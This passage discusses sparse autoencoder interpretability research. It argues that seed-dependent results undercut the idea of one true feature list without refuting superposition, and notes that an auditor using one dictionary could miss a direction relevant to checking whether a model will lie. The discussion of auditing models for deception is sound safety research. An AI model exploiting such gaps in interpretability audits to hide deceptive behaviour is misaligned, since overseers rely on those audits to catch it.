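Méloux and colleagues compare the situation with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but give the same predictions. Physicists use whichever version makes a problem easier and don't conclude that planets have no definite orbits. The comparison suits dictionaries with rotated axes better than it suits competing algorithms that respond differently to a swap.

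The seed results count strongly against the claim that a sparse autoencoder recovers the one true list of a network's features. They are much weaker evidence against superposition, since activations could still be sums of a few overlapping directions even if training doesn't always find the same ones. How much this matters depends on the goal. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so check that it will never lie. An auditor who relied on one dictionary could miss a direction that appears only in another. Someone who wants to change a single behaviour needs only one direction that works, and can test it directly on the model.
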